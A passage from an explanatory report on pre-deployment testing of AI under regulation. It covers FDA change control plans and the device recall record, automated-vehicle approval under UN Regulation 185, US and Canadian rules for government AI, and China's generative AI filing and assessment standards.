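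FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) divides a plan into three parts. First, the company describes each change specifically. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

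Suppose the FDA cleared the wrist software with a plan for one change, retraining on new X-rays to reduce false alarms. The protocol requires the company to:

1. take test images only from hospitals that supplied no training data, and keep them from the developers;
2. use the majority view of three radiologists as the reference standard;
3. run the original and retrained versions on the same images;
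4. release the update only if specificity is significantly higher and the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity stays above a loss of three percentage points.

The company tests both versions on 400 fractures and 1,000 healthy wrists. The original finds 360 fractures and the retrained version finds 364. The new version catches 14 that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one caught. When two versions are tested on the same cases, the uncertainty comes from the cases on which they differ. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of cases that only the new and only the old version gets right, the approximate interval for the change is

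$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b=14$, $c=10$ and $n=400$, sensitivity rises by one point, with an interval from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 3.4. The worst plausible loss is smaller than three points, so the update meets that criterion. On the healthy wrists, the new version corrects 45 of the old version's errors and makes 20 new ones. Specificity rises by 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.1, which excludes zero. The company can release the update without a new submission, but it still has to document the change, update the labelling and tell users how performance has changed.

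If the update had missed either criterion, the company would have had to record the failure and keep the old version in use. It could have tested again only if it had traced the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted batch of image files.

The company has to follow the protocol as well as pass the test. Suppose one radiologist leaves and the company uses the original hospital reports as the reference standard instead. It would very likely need a new submission, because the plan covered the change to the model but not this way of testing it. The FDA gives an example in which a new submission is required for this reason. The company would also need one to add a new function, such as detecting elbow fractures, or to offer the software directly to patients, however well the retrained model performed.

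The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the version it replaces. Comparing it only with the version it replaces could let small losses add up. For example, if each update were allowed to lose up to three percentage points of sensitivity, five updates that each lost two points would all pass, but the device would end up ten points less sensitive than the one the FDA reviewed.

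Under these plans, the FDA approves the method but doesn't review each result before release, so the final check is left to the company. In return, the company must commit to a pass mark before it knows how the retrained model will perform. This seems reasonable for narrow changes like the one above. It is harder to justify for software that updates itself automatically at each hospital, because doctors may rely on an update before anyone has looked at the results. The FDA will consider plans for such software, but says they are more complex.

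### How companies tested devices already on the market

Several research teams have used the FDA's public summaries to study how companies tested their devices. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Wu and colleagues reviewed 130 AI devices and found that 126 had been tested only in retrospective studies, which use data hospitals had already collected. Only 17 summaries reported results by demographic subgroup.

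Testing of later devices did not look much better. In *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, Windecker and colleagues reviewed 903 devices and found clinical performance studies for 505 of them. Of these, 41 had a prospective study, which follows new patients, 12 had a randomised trial, 145 had results by sex, and 117 had results by age group. Medical Device Network reported that the FDA has noted that retrospective tests and static benchmarks can establish a baseline but aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

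A public summary may leave out tests that the FDA's reviewers saw, so these counts probably understate how much companies tested. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a device usually has only the summary. In its draft guidance, the FDA encourages companies to publish more and includes a sample "model card" that lists a device's test data, results and limitations.

A retrospective study using stored X-rays is a good way to measure whether software can find a fracture, and it lets a company test hundreds of rare cases quickly. It can't show whether doctors in a busy department will notice the software's marks, or whether patients get better treatment as a result.

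Weak testing may also be related to recalls. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and most of the recalled devices had not undergone a clinical trial.

Most of the recalled devices had no clinical trial, but neither did most devices that were never recalled, which weakens the evidence that missing trials led to recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their products may be worse tested, or they may be used in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault. A recall can also mean a software correction rather than withdrawal from sale. The early timing of the recalls is stronger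 evidence, since it suggests that some of the faults could have been found before launch.

### Where other countries' tests differ

Britain can be more lenient than the United States. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 place some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where the manufacturer declares its own product compliant and no outside body reviews the tests. The regulator has said it plans to move much of this software into higher classes, so a manufacturer should check the current classification.

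Canada's approach is closer to the FDA's. In its February 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices, Health Canada also provides for change control plans, and it expects companies to consider how performance may differ by sex, gender and other characteristics of the Canadian population.

Japan lets companies seek approval for some software in two stages. A company can first get approval for limited claims, mainly on the basis of performance tests, and then collect clinical evidence while the software is in use to support stronger claims. The maker of the wrist product might first sell it as a tool that marks unusual areas on an X-ray and only later claim that it improves diagnosis.

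In January 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline on reviewing generative AI medical devices. It gives companies official advice on testing these products, which the US FDA hasn't yet provided.

China can be the most demanding of the five. Classification rules from 2021 put software that helps doctors make decisions in the highest risk class if its algorithm is new to medical use. Such a product needs a clinical evaluation, which often means a trial in several Chinese hospitals, so a US company with a good retrospective study may have to run a new study with new patients.

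## Testing an automated vehicle before public use

A company can test software that detects fractures on stored X-rays because the software's answer doesn't change the image. Stored video is much less useful for testing a driving system, because if the system brakes when the recorded car didn't, the video no longer shows what would have happened next. Developers therefore use closed tracks, public roads and simulators that respond to the car's actions. Countries follow one of two legal models, and this mainly determines whether someone outside the company must check the results before launch.

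### Type approval and self-certification

Under *type approval*, a manufacturer can't sell a vehicle until a government authority approves its design. The authority, or a testing body it appoints (a *technical service*), examines documents and tests sample vehicles. The approval covers every vehicle built to that design. Britain, Japan and China use versions of this system.

The United States uses *self-certification*. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. The federal standards cover parts such as brakes and seat belts, but none measures how well an automated system drives. NHTSA regulates the safety of vehicle design, while the states regulate drivers and vehicle operation. Some states have used that power to require permits.

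A case in San Francisco involved both levels. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the street. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement on type approval. A vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China aren't members of that agreement, but they belong to a 1998 agreement that covers the parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26. Each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating that text into its own law or explain in writing why it can't, according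 to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Regulation 185 was not in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months after that date unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of about a month, which is shorter than the treaty procedure takes.

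The manufacturer has to show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The authority looks at three kinds of evidence:

- **The safety management system.** Auditors check how the company finds and controls hazards, from design until after sale.
- **The safety case.** This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough in its *operational design domain*, the conditions it is built for. An example would be city streets below 50 km/h without snow. Developers of general-purpose AI models have since borrowed the idea.
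- **Test results.** These come from simulation, tracks and public roads, and the authority judges them together.

The regulation has few numerical pass marks. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after launch than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports on the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). US carmakers objected to the vagueness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) urged NHTSA to seek verifiable requirements and singled out the phrase "competent and careful". Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, and no approach is preferred.

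One manufacturer could therefore compare its system with average crash rates, and another could use a model of an attentive driver. Guidance in an older UN regulation on automated lane keeping contains such a model. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, so a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 metres before braking begins. A manufacturer can test its system against this model in the same situations and require the system to avoid every collision that the modelled driver avoids. A shared benchmark like this would resolve much of the carmakers' complaint for common situations, but it would help little with unusual ones, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

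The text also has gaps. In autumn 2026, British officials listed requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Proposed amendments are due by January 2029. Until then, it would help a manufacturer to agree in advance with its approval authority on how it will show compliance with each clause.

### Britain, China and California

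Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle will need government authorisation as well as type approval. To be authorised, it must be able to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform type approval. Authorisation will depend on a statement of safety principles, which the government published in draft on 17 June in its consultation document, *Automated vehicles* (2026). CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* lists ten principles, all intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the earlier act of 2018.

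China has more detailed rules. It published its first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard covers Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can prompt a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no person within their operational design domain. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run simulations, track tests and road tests during development. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, the authorities then review the company's safety capability and audit its safety file, and a third party runs confirmatory tests of all three kinds. The standard also sets requirements for specific scenarios, including some based on Chinese traffic.

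According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Until then, only a recommended version from 2024 exists. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would add an independent test of whether the vehicle obeys traffic rules. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, records that the draft had its first reading in August and that a proposed test method was released for comment in September.

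California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. On 28 April 2026 it announced new regulations that also open the state to heavy trucks, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The regulations are already in force. Companies must now submit a safety case, and robotaxi companies must also meet separate Public Utilities Commission requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Most vehicles need 50,000 miles of testing for each level of driverless permission, and heavy trucks need 500,000, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

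At the federal level, NHTSA is rewriting its guidance on automated driving, but the guidance will be voluntary. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### Testing a cut-in 100,000 times

A *scenario* describes a stretch of road, the other road users and what each does. Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer must explain how it identifies scenarios, and must cover normal driving, critical situations and failures such as a dead sensor. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. Engineers can take scenarios from recorded traffic and crash reports, work them out from traffic law and hazard analysis, or generate them at random. They need more than one method because recordings contain few emergencies and experts overlook things.

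Suppose a driverless taxi must handle a car that cuts in from the next lane. The engineers can vary the taxi's speed, the other car's speed, the gap between them, how hard the other car then brakes, and how slippery the road is. Ten values for each would give 100,000 versions of the test. If each took 20 seconds, driving them one after another would take about 23 days, but 1,000 simulators running at normal speed would finish in about half an hour.

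Most of those versions are easy. Engineers therefore also use search software, which finds the runs that came closest to a collision and tries similar values. This is a good way to discover faults, but the share of runs that fail then says little about the failure rate on real roads. Suppose the engineers run 5,000 cut-ins with a gap under ten metres and 5,000 with a longer gap. The taxi crashes in 40 of the first group and one of the second, or 0.41% overall. If only 1% of real cut-ins have such a short gap, the estimated rate is

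$$0.01\times 0.8\% + 0.99\times 0.02\% \approx 0.028\%$$

That is about one crash in 3,600 cut-ins, roughly a fifteenth of the raw figure. The estimate is very uncertain because the single crash in the second group accounts for about 70% of it. The engineers should run many more ordinary cut-ins before relying on it.

The manufacturer must also set a measure and a target for how well its tests cover the operational design domain. For example, it might list every combination of road type, weather and light, and require at least 500 runs in each. Real-world tests are one of the three sources of evidence under the regulation. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes beyond the paragraphs it quotes from the regulation when it argues that miles driven are not evidence.

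Simulated tests are of little use if the simulator is wrong, so engineers recreate some scenarios on a track and compare the results. If the taxi stops 2.1 metres short of a dummy pedestrian on the track but 3.0 metres short in the simulator, the simulator overstates the gap by 0.9 metres, and a simulated near miss of half a metre could be a real collision. A match on a dry road doesn't validate the simulator for rain, and correct braking doesn't prove that the simulated camera images are realistic. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, from another vendor, describes duties in the draft UN text to document a simulator's limits and estimated errors, and to explain any mismatch with real tests.

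Vehicle testing is the most automated of the established regimes because software can both run a test and score it. A simulator records at once whether the taxi hit anything, how close it came to doing so and whether it broke the speed limit. By contrast, a lender waits a year to learn whether a loan defaults, and a device maker needs radiologists to read its test images. The taxi company can repeat every test overnight for each new software version. MITRE's *Advancing the Use of Simulation in ADS Safety Assurance* (2024) stresses that simulation can also include situations too dangerous to stage on a road.

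Newer designs make failures harder to explain. In an *end-to-end* system, one AI model handles everything from camera image to steering. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns with the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems are hard to inspect and their behaviour can be hard to reproduce. A developer can still count how often a vehicle with such a system crashes in simulation, but may not learn why it crashes.

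### Why road miles can't prove safety before launch

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than the human one, this probability must be at most 5% when $\lambda$ equals the human rate:

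$$m=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09/100{,}000{,}000}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a system whose true death rate was half the human rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same throughout, but developers change theirs far more often than every 12 years.

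California's requirement is much smaller. By the $3/n$ rule, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the true rate is probably below one crash per 17,000 miles. US drivers have a police-reported crash roughly every 500,000 miles, so even the truck requirement couldn't show that a system matches them. The mileage is better understood as a check that the company can operate its vehicles and has driven them in a fair variety of ordinary traffic.

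A decision to launch therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, including simulation, track tests and less serious but more frequent events, and on an argument connecting that evidence to the risk of serious harm. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how the robotaxi company Waymo makes this decision in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. They treat readiness as a judgement about the risk that remains in each new deployment.

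### What large fleets have added

Waymo's cars have driven far enough to give direct evidence on some outcomes. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas, and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries. Waymo later reported a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles up to September 2025. The researchers work for Waymo, and the human benchmarks need adjusting because people don't report every crash. But modest errors in the benchmarks wouldn't remove a difference this large.

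These figures don't establish whether the death rate is lower than for human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence. The count also depends on which crashes qualify. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. A count of all fatal crashes involving automated cars would include this one.

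Waymo's record in Phoenix and San Francisco is decent evidence of how its vehicles will perform in a similar city, but weaker evidence of how they will perform in snow. It provides almost no evidence of how a competitor's vehicles will perform when they first launch. Waymo could collect this evidence only after it had started carrying passengers.

Near misses can provide information sooner. In October 2026, the European Commission presented an analysis of human driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. Automated cars may crash in different ways from human drivers, so these measures need checking on automated fleets.

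Records of dangerously close approaches could help a regulator test a safety case early on. Suppose a company's simulations predict one such approach every 5,000 miles, but its first 50 taxis record one every 1,000 miles. The regulator would have good reason to distrust the simulations and stop the fleet from growing, long before there were enough injuries to compare.

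## Testing AI before a government agency uses it

When a government agency wants to use AI in its own work, it usually decides for itself whether the testing was good enough. A transport regulator, by contrast, can keep a company's vehicles off the road until it accepts the company's evidence. The United States and Canada both require agencies to test some AI before using it, but a tool that needs a test in one country may not need one in the other.

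### What US agencies have to test

The US rules come from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), by Russell Vought. He directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memo doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its risk rules don't apply to intelligence agencies. It gives the public no rights, so a person refused a benefit probably can't sue the agency for failing to test its AI.

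The testing duty applies only to *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, health, or access to credit or public services. Vought lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for a decision or action. They include benefit decisions, detection of benefit fraud, medical diagnosis and screening of applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

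An agency must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. It must test the AI and complete an impact assessment before deployment. It must also monitor the AI in use, train the staff who operate it, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

Under the testing clause, the agency must develop tests and risk mitigation plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes. The clause doesn't set a metric, sample size or pass mark. An agency that can't see the model, code or data must still test. It can query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

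Suppose a department wants to buy a service that flags suspicious benefit claims, and the vendor keeps its model secret. The department can still test the service by sending the vendor 3,000 closed claims and withholding the outcomes, so that the vendor can't tune the model to them. If fraud is more common in this sample than among the claims the service will screen, the department has to adjust for the difference before estimating what share of the flags will be correct in use.

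The impact assessment compares the expected benefits with the existing process. It also covers data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and when the agency will reassess the AI. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the AI must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. M-25-21 doesn't require a third-party tester.

The minimum practices have two main exemptions. An agency can skip them for a pilot that is limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer, though it should still apply them where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

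Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

### When AI is a "principal basis" for a decision

Many agencies have avoided the testing duty by concluding that their AI only informs a person who makes the decision. In their 2025 inventories, agencies listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

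On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, encouraged the narrower reading by advising agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). OPM reasons that officials supply the justification for a decision when they independently review the data and logic before adopting the AI's work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will greatly affect who gets hired.

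OPM's argument depends on officials having time for a real review. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency could check whether reviewers catch errors by mixing 100 deliberately wrong recommendations into a training exercise. If reviewers correct 90 of them, OPM's reasoning is plausible for that tool. If they correct only 30, the AI is in effect deciding many of the cases, and the agency should test it as high-impact.

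### What agencies reported after the April 2026 deadline

When agencies' AI compliance plans came due in September 2025, FedScoop could find only about 20 plans across 22 agencies. The 2025 inventories listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required risk information. Agencies began publishing those inventories in January, so the 85% figure mostly describes the period before the deadline.

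Shortly after the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives their answers and compares them with the updated inventories.

| Agency | High-impact uses after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed, with the compliance fields filled in; four others retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
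| Labor | One; all practices reported as complete |
| NASA | One; monitoring still in development and independent review unfinished |
| State | Two, neither with information on an appeal process; a third retired |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed that didn't meet every requirement; another reclassified as not high-impact |
| Energy | Two deployed uses reclassified as not high-impact |

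The Environmental Protection Agency should have stopped using its non-compliant tool unless it had a waiver. The Energy Department's reclassifications are easier to defend, because both tools were versions of Microsoft's general office assistant, Copilot. The department also reported one of the few waivers in use, which exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. It didn't need that waiver, because it hadn't classified the tool as high-impact.

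The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security neither answered the reporters nor posted an update at that stage. Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several unexplained changes. The border agency downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities and deleted the risk information it had published. The immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, although it had been in operation since September 2025. It also disclosed that a translation tool used in immigration interviews had been running since June 2025.

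The department also retired four tools, including one that scored how likely migrants were to abscond and another that screened CVs. The deadline may have prompted this, but the inventory has no test results to show whether the tools had failed.

Even a complete entry is weak evidence of good testing. The public can see that an agency reported testing a tool, but judging compliance would require the test data, the error rates and the reasons for accepting those rates.

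The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, doesn't appear to have audited the testing duty by early December 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers how agencies buy AI and urges them to learn from past purchases. The closest thing to an audit came in September from the inspector general of the Small Business Administration. The agency had reported no high-impact uses, but the inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21's list supports that view because it includes fraud detection. The agency accepted all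 six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada avoids much of the argument about whether an AI system's output is the principal basis for a decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, its rules cover any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A tool that only makes recommendations to an official can therefore be covered.

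Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. The assessment is an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm, data, impact and type of decision. Riskier answers add impact points. Other questions give points for safeguards, such as consulting affected groups and checking data quality. If a department earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points, the impact score drops by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four impact levels.

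The main duties in the directive's April 2024 version were:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Up to 25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Bias testing of data and model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peer review | No | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | May be automated | May be automated | Human | Human |
| Special approval to operate | No | No | Head of department | Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) |

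At levels 2 to 4, a department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out later amendments, so these details are worth checking against the current text.

The directive requires the bias test at every level but sets no limit on the difference between groups. Peer reviewers can question the limit a department chooses. They needn't come from outside government, since the directive allows qualified experts from other public institutions as well as academics and contractors.

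### Scoring a benefits tool

Suppose a Canadian department pays a disability benefit and wants software to sort the applications. Officers will decide the strongest ones within a week, and the rest will wait about three months for a detailed review. The directive applies because the software supports an administrative decision, even though it never refuses anyone.

The department's answers score 58% of the available impact points, partly because the system uses health data and the applicants may badly need the money. The department scores only 60% of the safeguard points, which is too low to reduce its impact score, so the system is at level 3. The system needs a bias test, a peer review and approval from the head of the department, and an officer must make each final decision.

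With 80% of the safeguard points, the score would fall to

$$58\%\times 0.85=49.3\%$$

and the system would drop to level 2. The department could then run it without special approval and could later automate some of the decisions. Some reduction is fair, because the safeguards may well protect applicants. But the department answers the questions itself, and near a boundary it has an incentive to be generous. It can't lower the level simply by carrying out the duties in the table. According to Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level changes only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

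For the bias test, the department runs the software on 2,000 old applications that officers eventually approved. The software sends 150 of the 1,500 English applications (10%) to the slow queue and 80 of the 500 French ones (16%). The gap is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The department could send all French applications straight to officers while it looks for the cause, then test the corrected version on different applications.

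A US agency with the same tool would have good reason to treat it as high-impact, although the agency might argue that no test is needed because officers make the decisions. The software alone determines who waits three months, and such a delay can have a material effect on someone without an income.

British equality law can also lead a public body to test AI before using it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by using live facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data secret, but the court held that this didn't relieve the police of their duty. A British department buying the benefits tool would have to make similar enquiries, though the law doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

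### What a government can demand as a customer

Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed US government AI uses for which agencies gave details. Agencies therefore often need a vendor's cooperation to test a tool, and the contract is their best chance to secure that cooperation. M-25-22, a companion memo to M-25-21, adds risk management obligations to federal AI purchases, according to OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026).

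A third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), tells agencies to require that the large language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users and a way to report problems. They may also ask for the vendor's bias test results, but they don't have to run a test. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

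The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause lets the government run automated tests of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report changes that materially worsen the model's performance or safeguards. An agency can then repeat its tests, but it may already have used the worse version for several days.

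Such a clause can be quicker to introduce than a statute, and a vendor that wants to keep a large customer has a strong reason to cooperate. If the vendor sells the same version to everyone, private customers benefit too. But GSA has reserved a right to test without committing to use it. The government also hasn't announced the test's factors or pass mark, so vendors can't prepare for it. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters on earlier drafts were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

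A government may also use its buying power for aims other than safety or accuracy. For instance, the Pentagon's October 2026 guidance supports the president's directives on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

Procurement rules work less well when an agency buys through a reseller. Vought acknowledges that how much the agency can learn then depends on whether the developer is willing to help. A small agency may have little bargaining power on its own. An official who has already promised savings from a new tool also has little reason to look hard for its faults.

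Regulating the seller solves some of these problems. The FDA reviews a medical device before any hospital buys it, and its reviewers don't need the device to succeed. But a regulator can't test a product on every agency's cases. A fraud detector that works well on ordinary claims may wrongly flag flood victims, who often apply from temporary addresses and without their usual documents. A disaster relief agency would still have to test for that itself.

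## Testing a generative AI service for the public in China

China's standard for generative AI services sets a minimum number of questions on each subject, minimum sample sizes and the share of answers that must be acceptable. Most of the duties described so far leave the questions, sample size and pass mark to the tester. The subjects include discrimination, privacy, harm to health and political speech that the Chinese government forbids, so to pass, a company must also show that its model censors political content.

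### Filing and registration

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a factory that gives a chatbot only to its own engineers. The measures require a safety assessment and a filing if a service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation", which roughly means that it could influence what many people think or do. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI rules, lists the same trigger in two earlier sets of rules, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on synthetic media. The trigger has no numerical threshold, so a company that opens a general chatbot to everyone should assume that it applies.

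A company can launch a service by filing or registering it. A company with its own model *files* the service, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes the completed filings. A company whose app directly calls a model that someone else has filed only *registers* the app with the local cyberspace office. Providers start either procedure locally, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that providers filing a service must also file its algorithm with the CAC, a requirement known as "dual filing".

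Suppose a travel company in Chengdu wants to offer a public chatbot. If its app passes customers' questions to a filed model and displays the answers, the company registers the app. If it trains its own model, it has to file. If it downloads an open model and retrains it on travel guides, it is doing more than calling a filed model, so it should expect to file. It should also ask the provincial office before it builds anything else.

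The number of filed services has grown quickly. China had 346 at the end of March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). By the end of that year there were 748 filed services and 435 registered apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October 2026. A launched app must prominently display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

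### The two standards and the assessment report

The measures don't explain how to carry out the safety assessment. In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, provided instructions in a technical document known as TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but its stated purpose is to support filing, registration, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignores it will have trouble persuading the regulator that its assessment was adequate.

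Under TC260-003, the company can assess itself or hire a third party. The assessor marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attaches evidence. For an in-house assessment, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part all sign the report. A company that misses a requirement can still submit the report, but it must describe what it has done so far and how it plans to comply. It can also argue that a different measure achieves the same effect.

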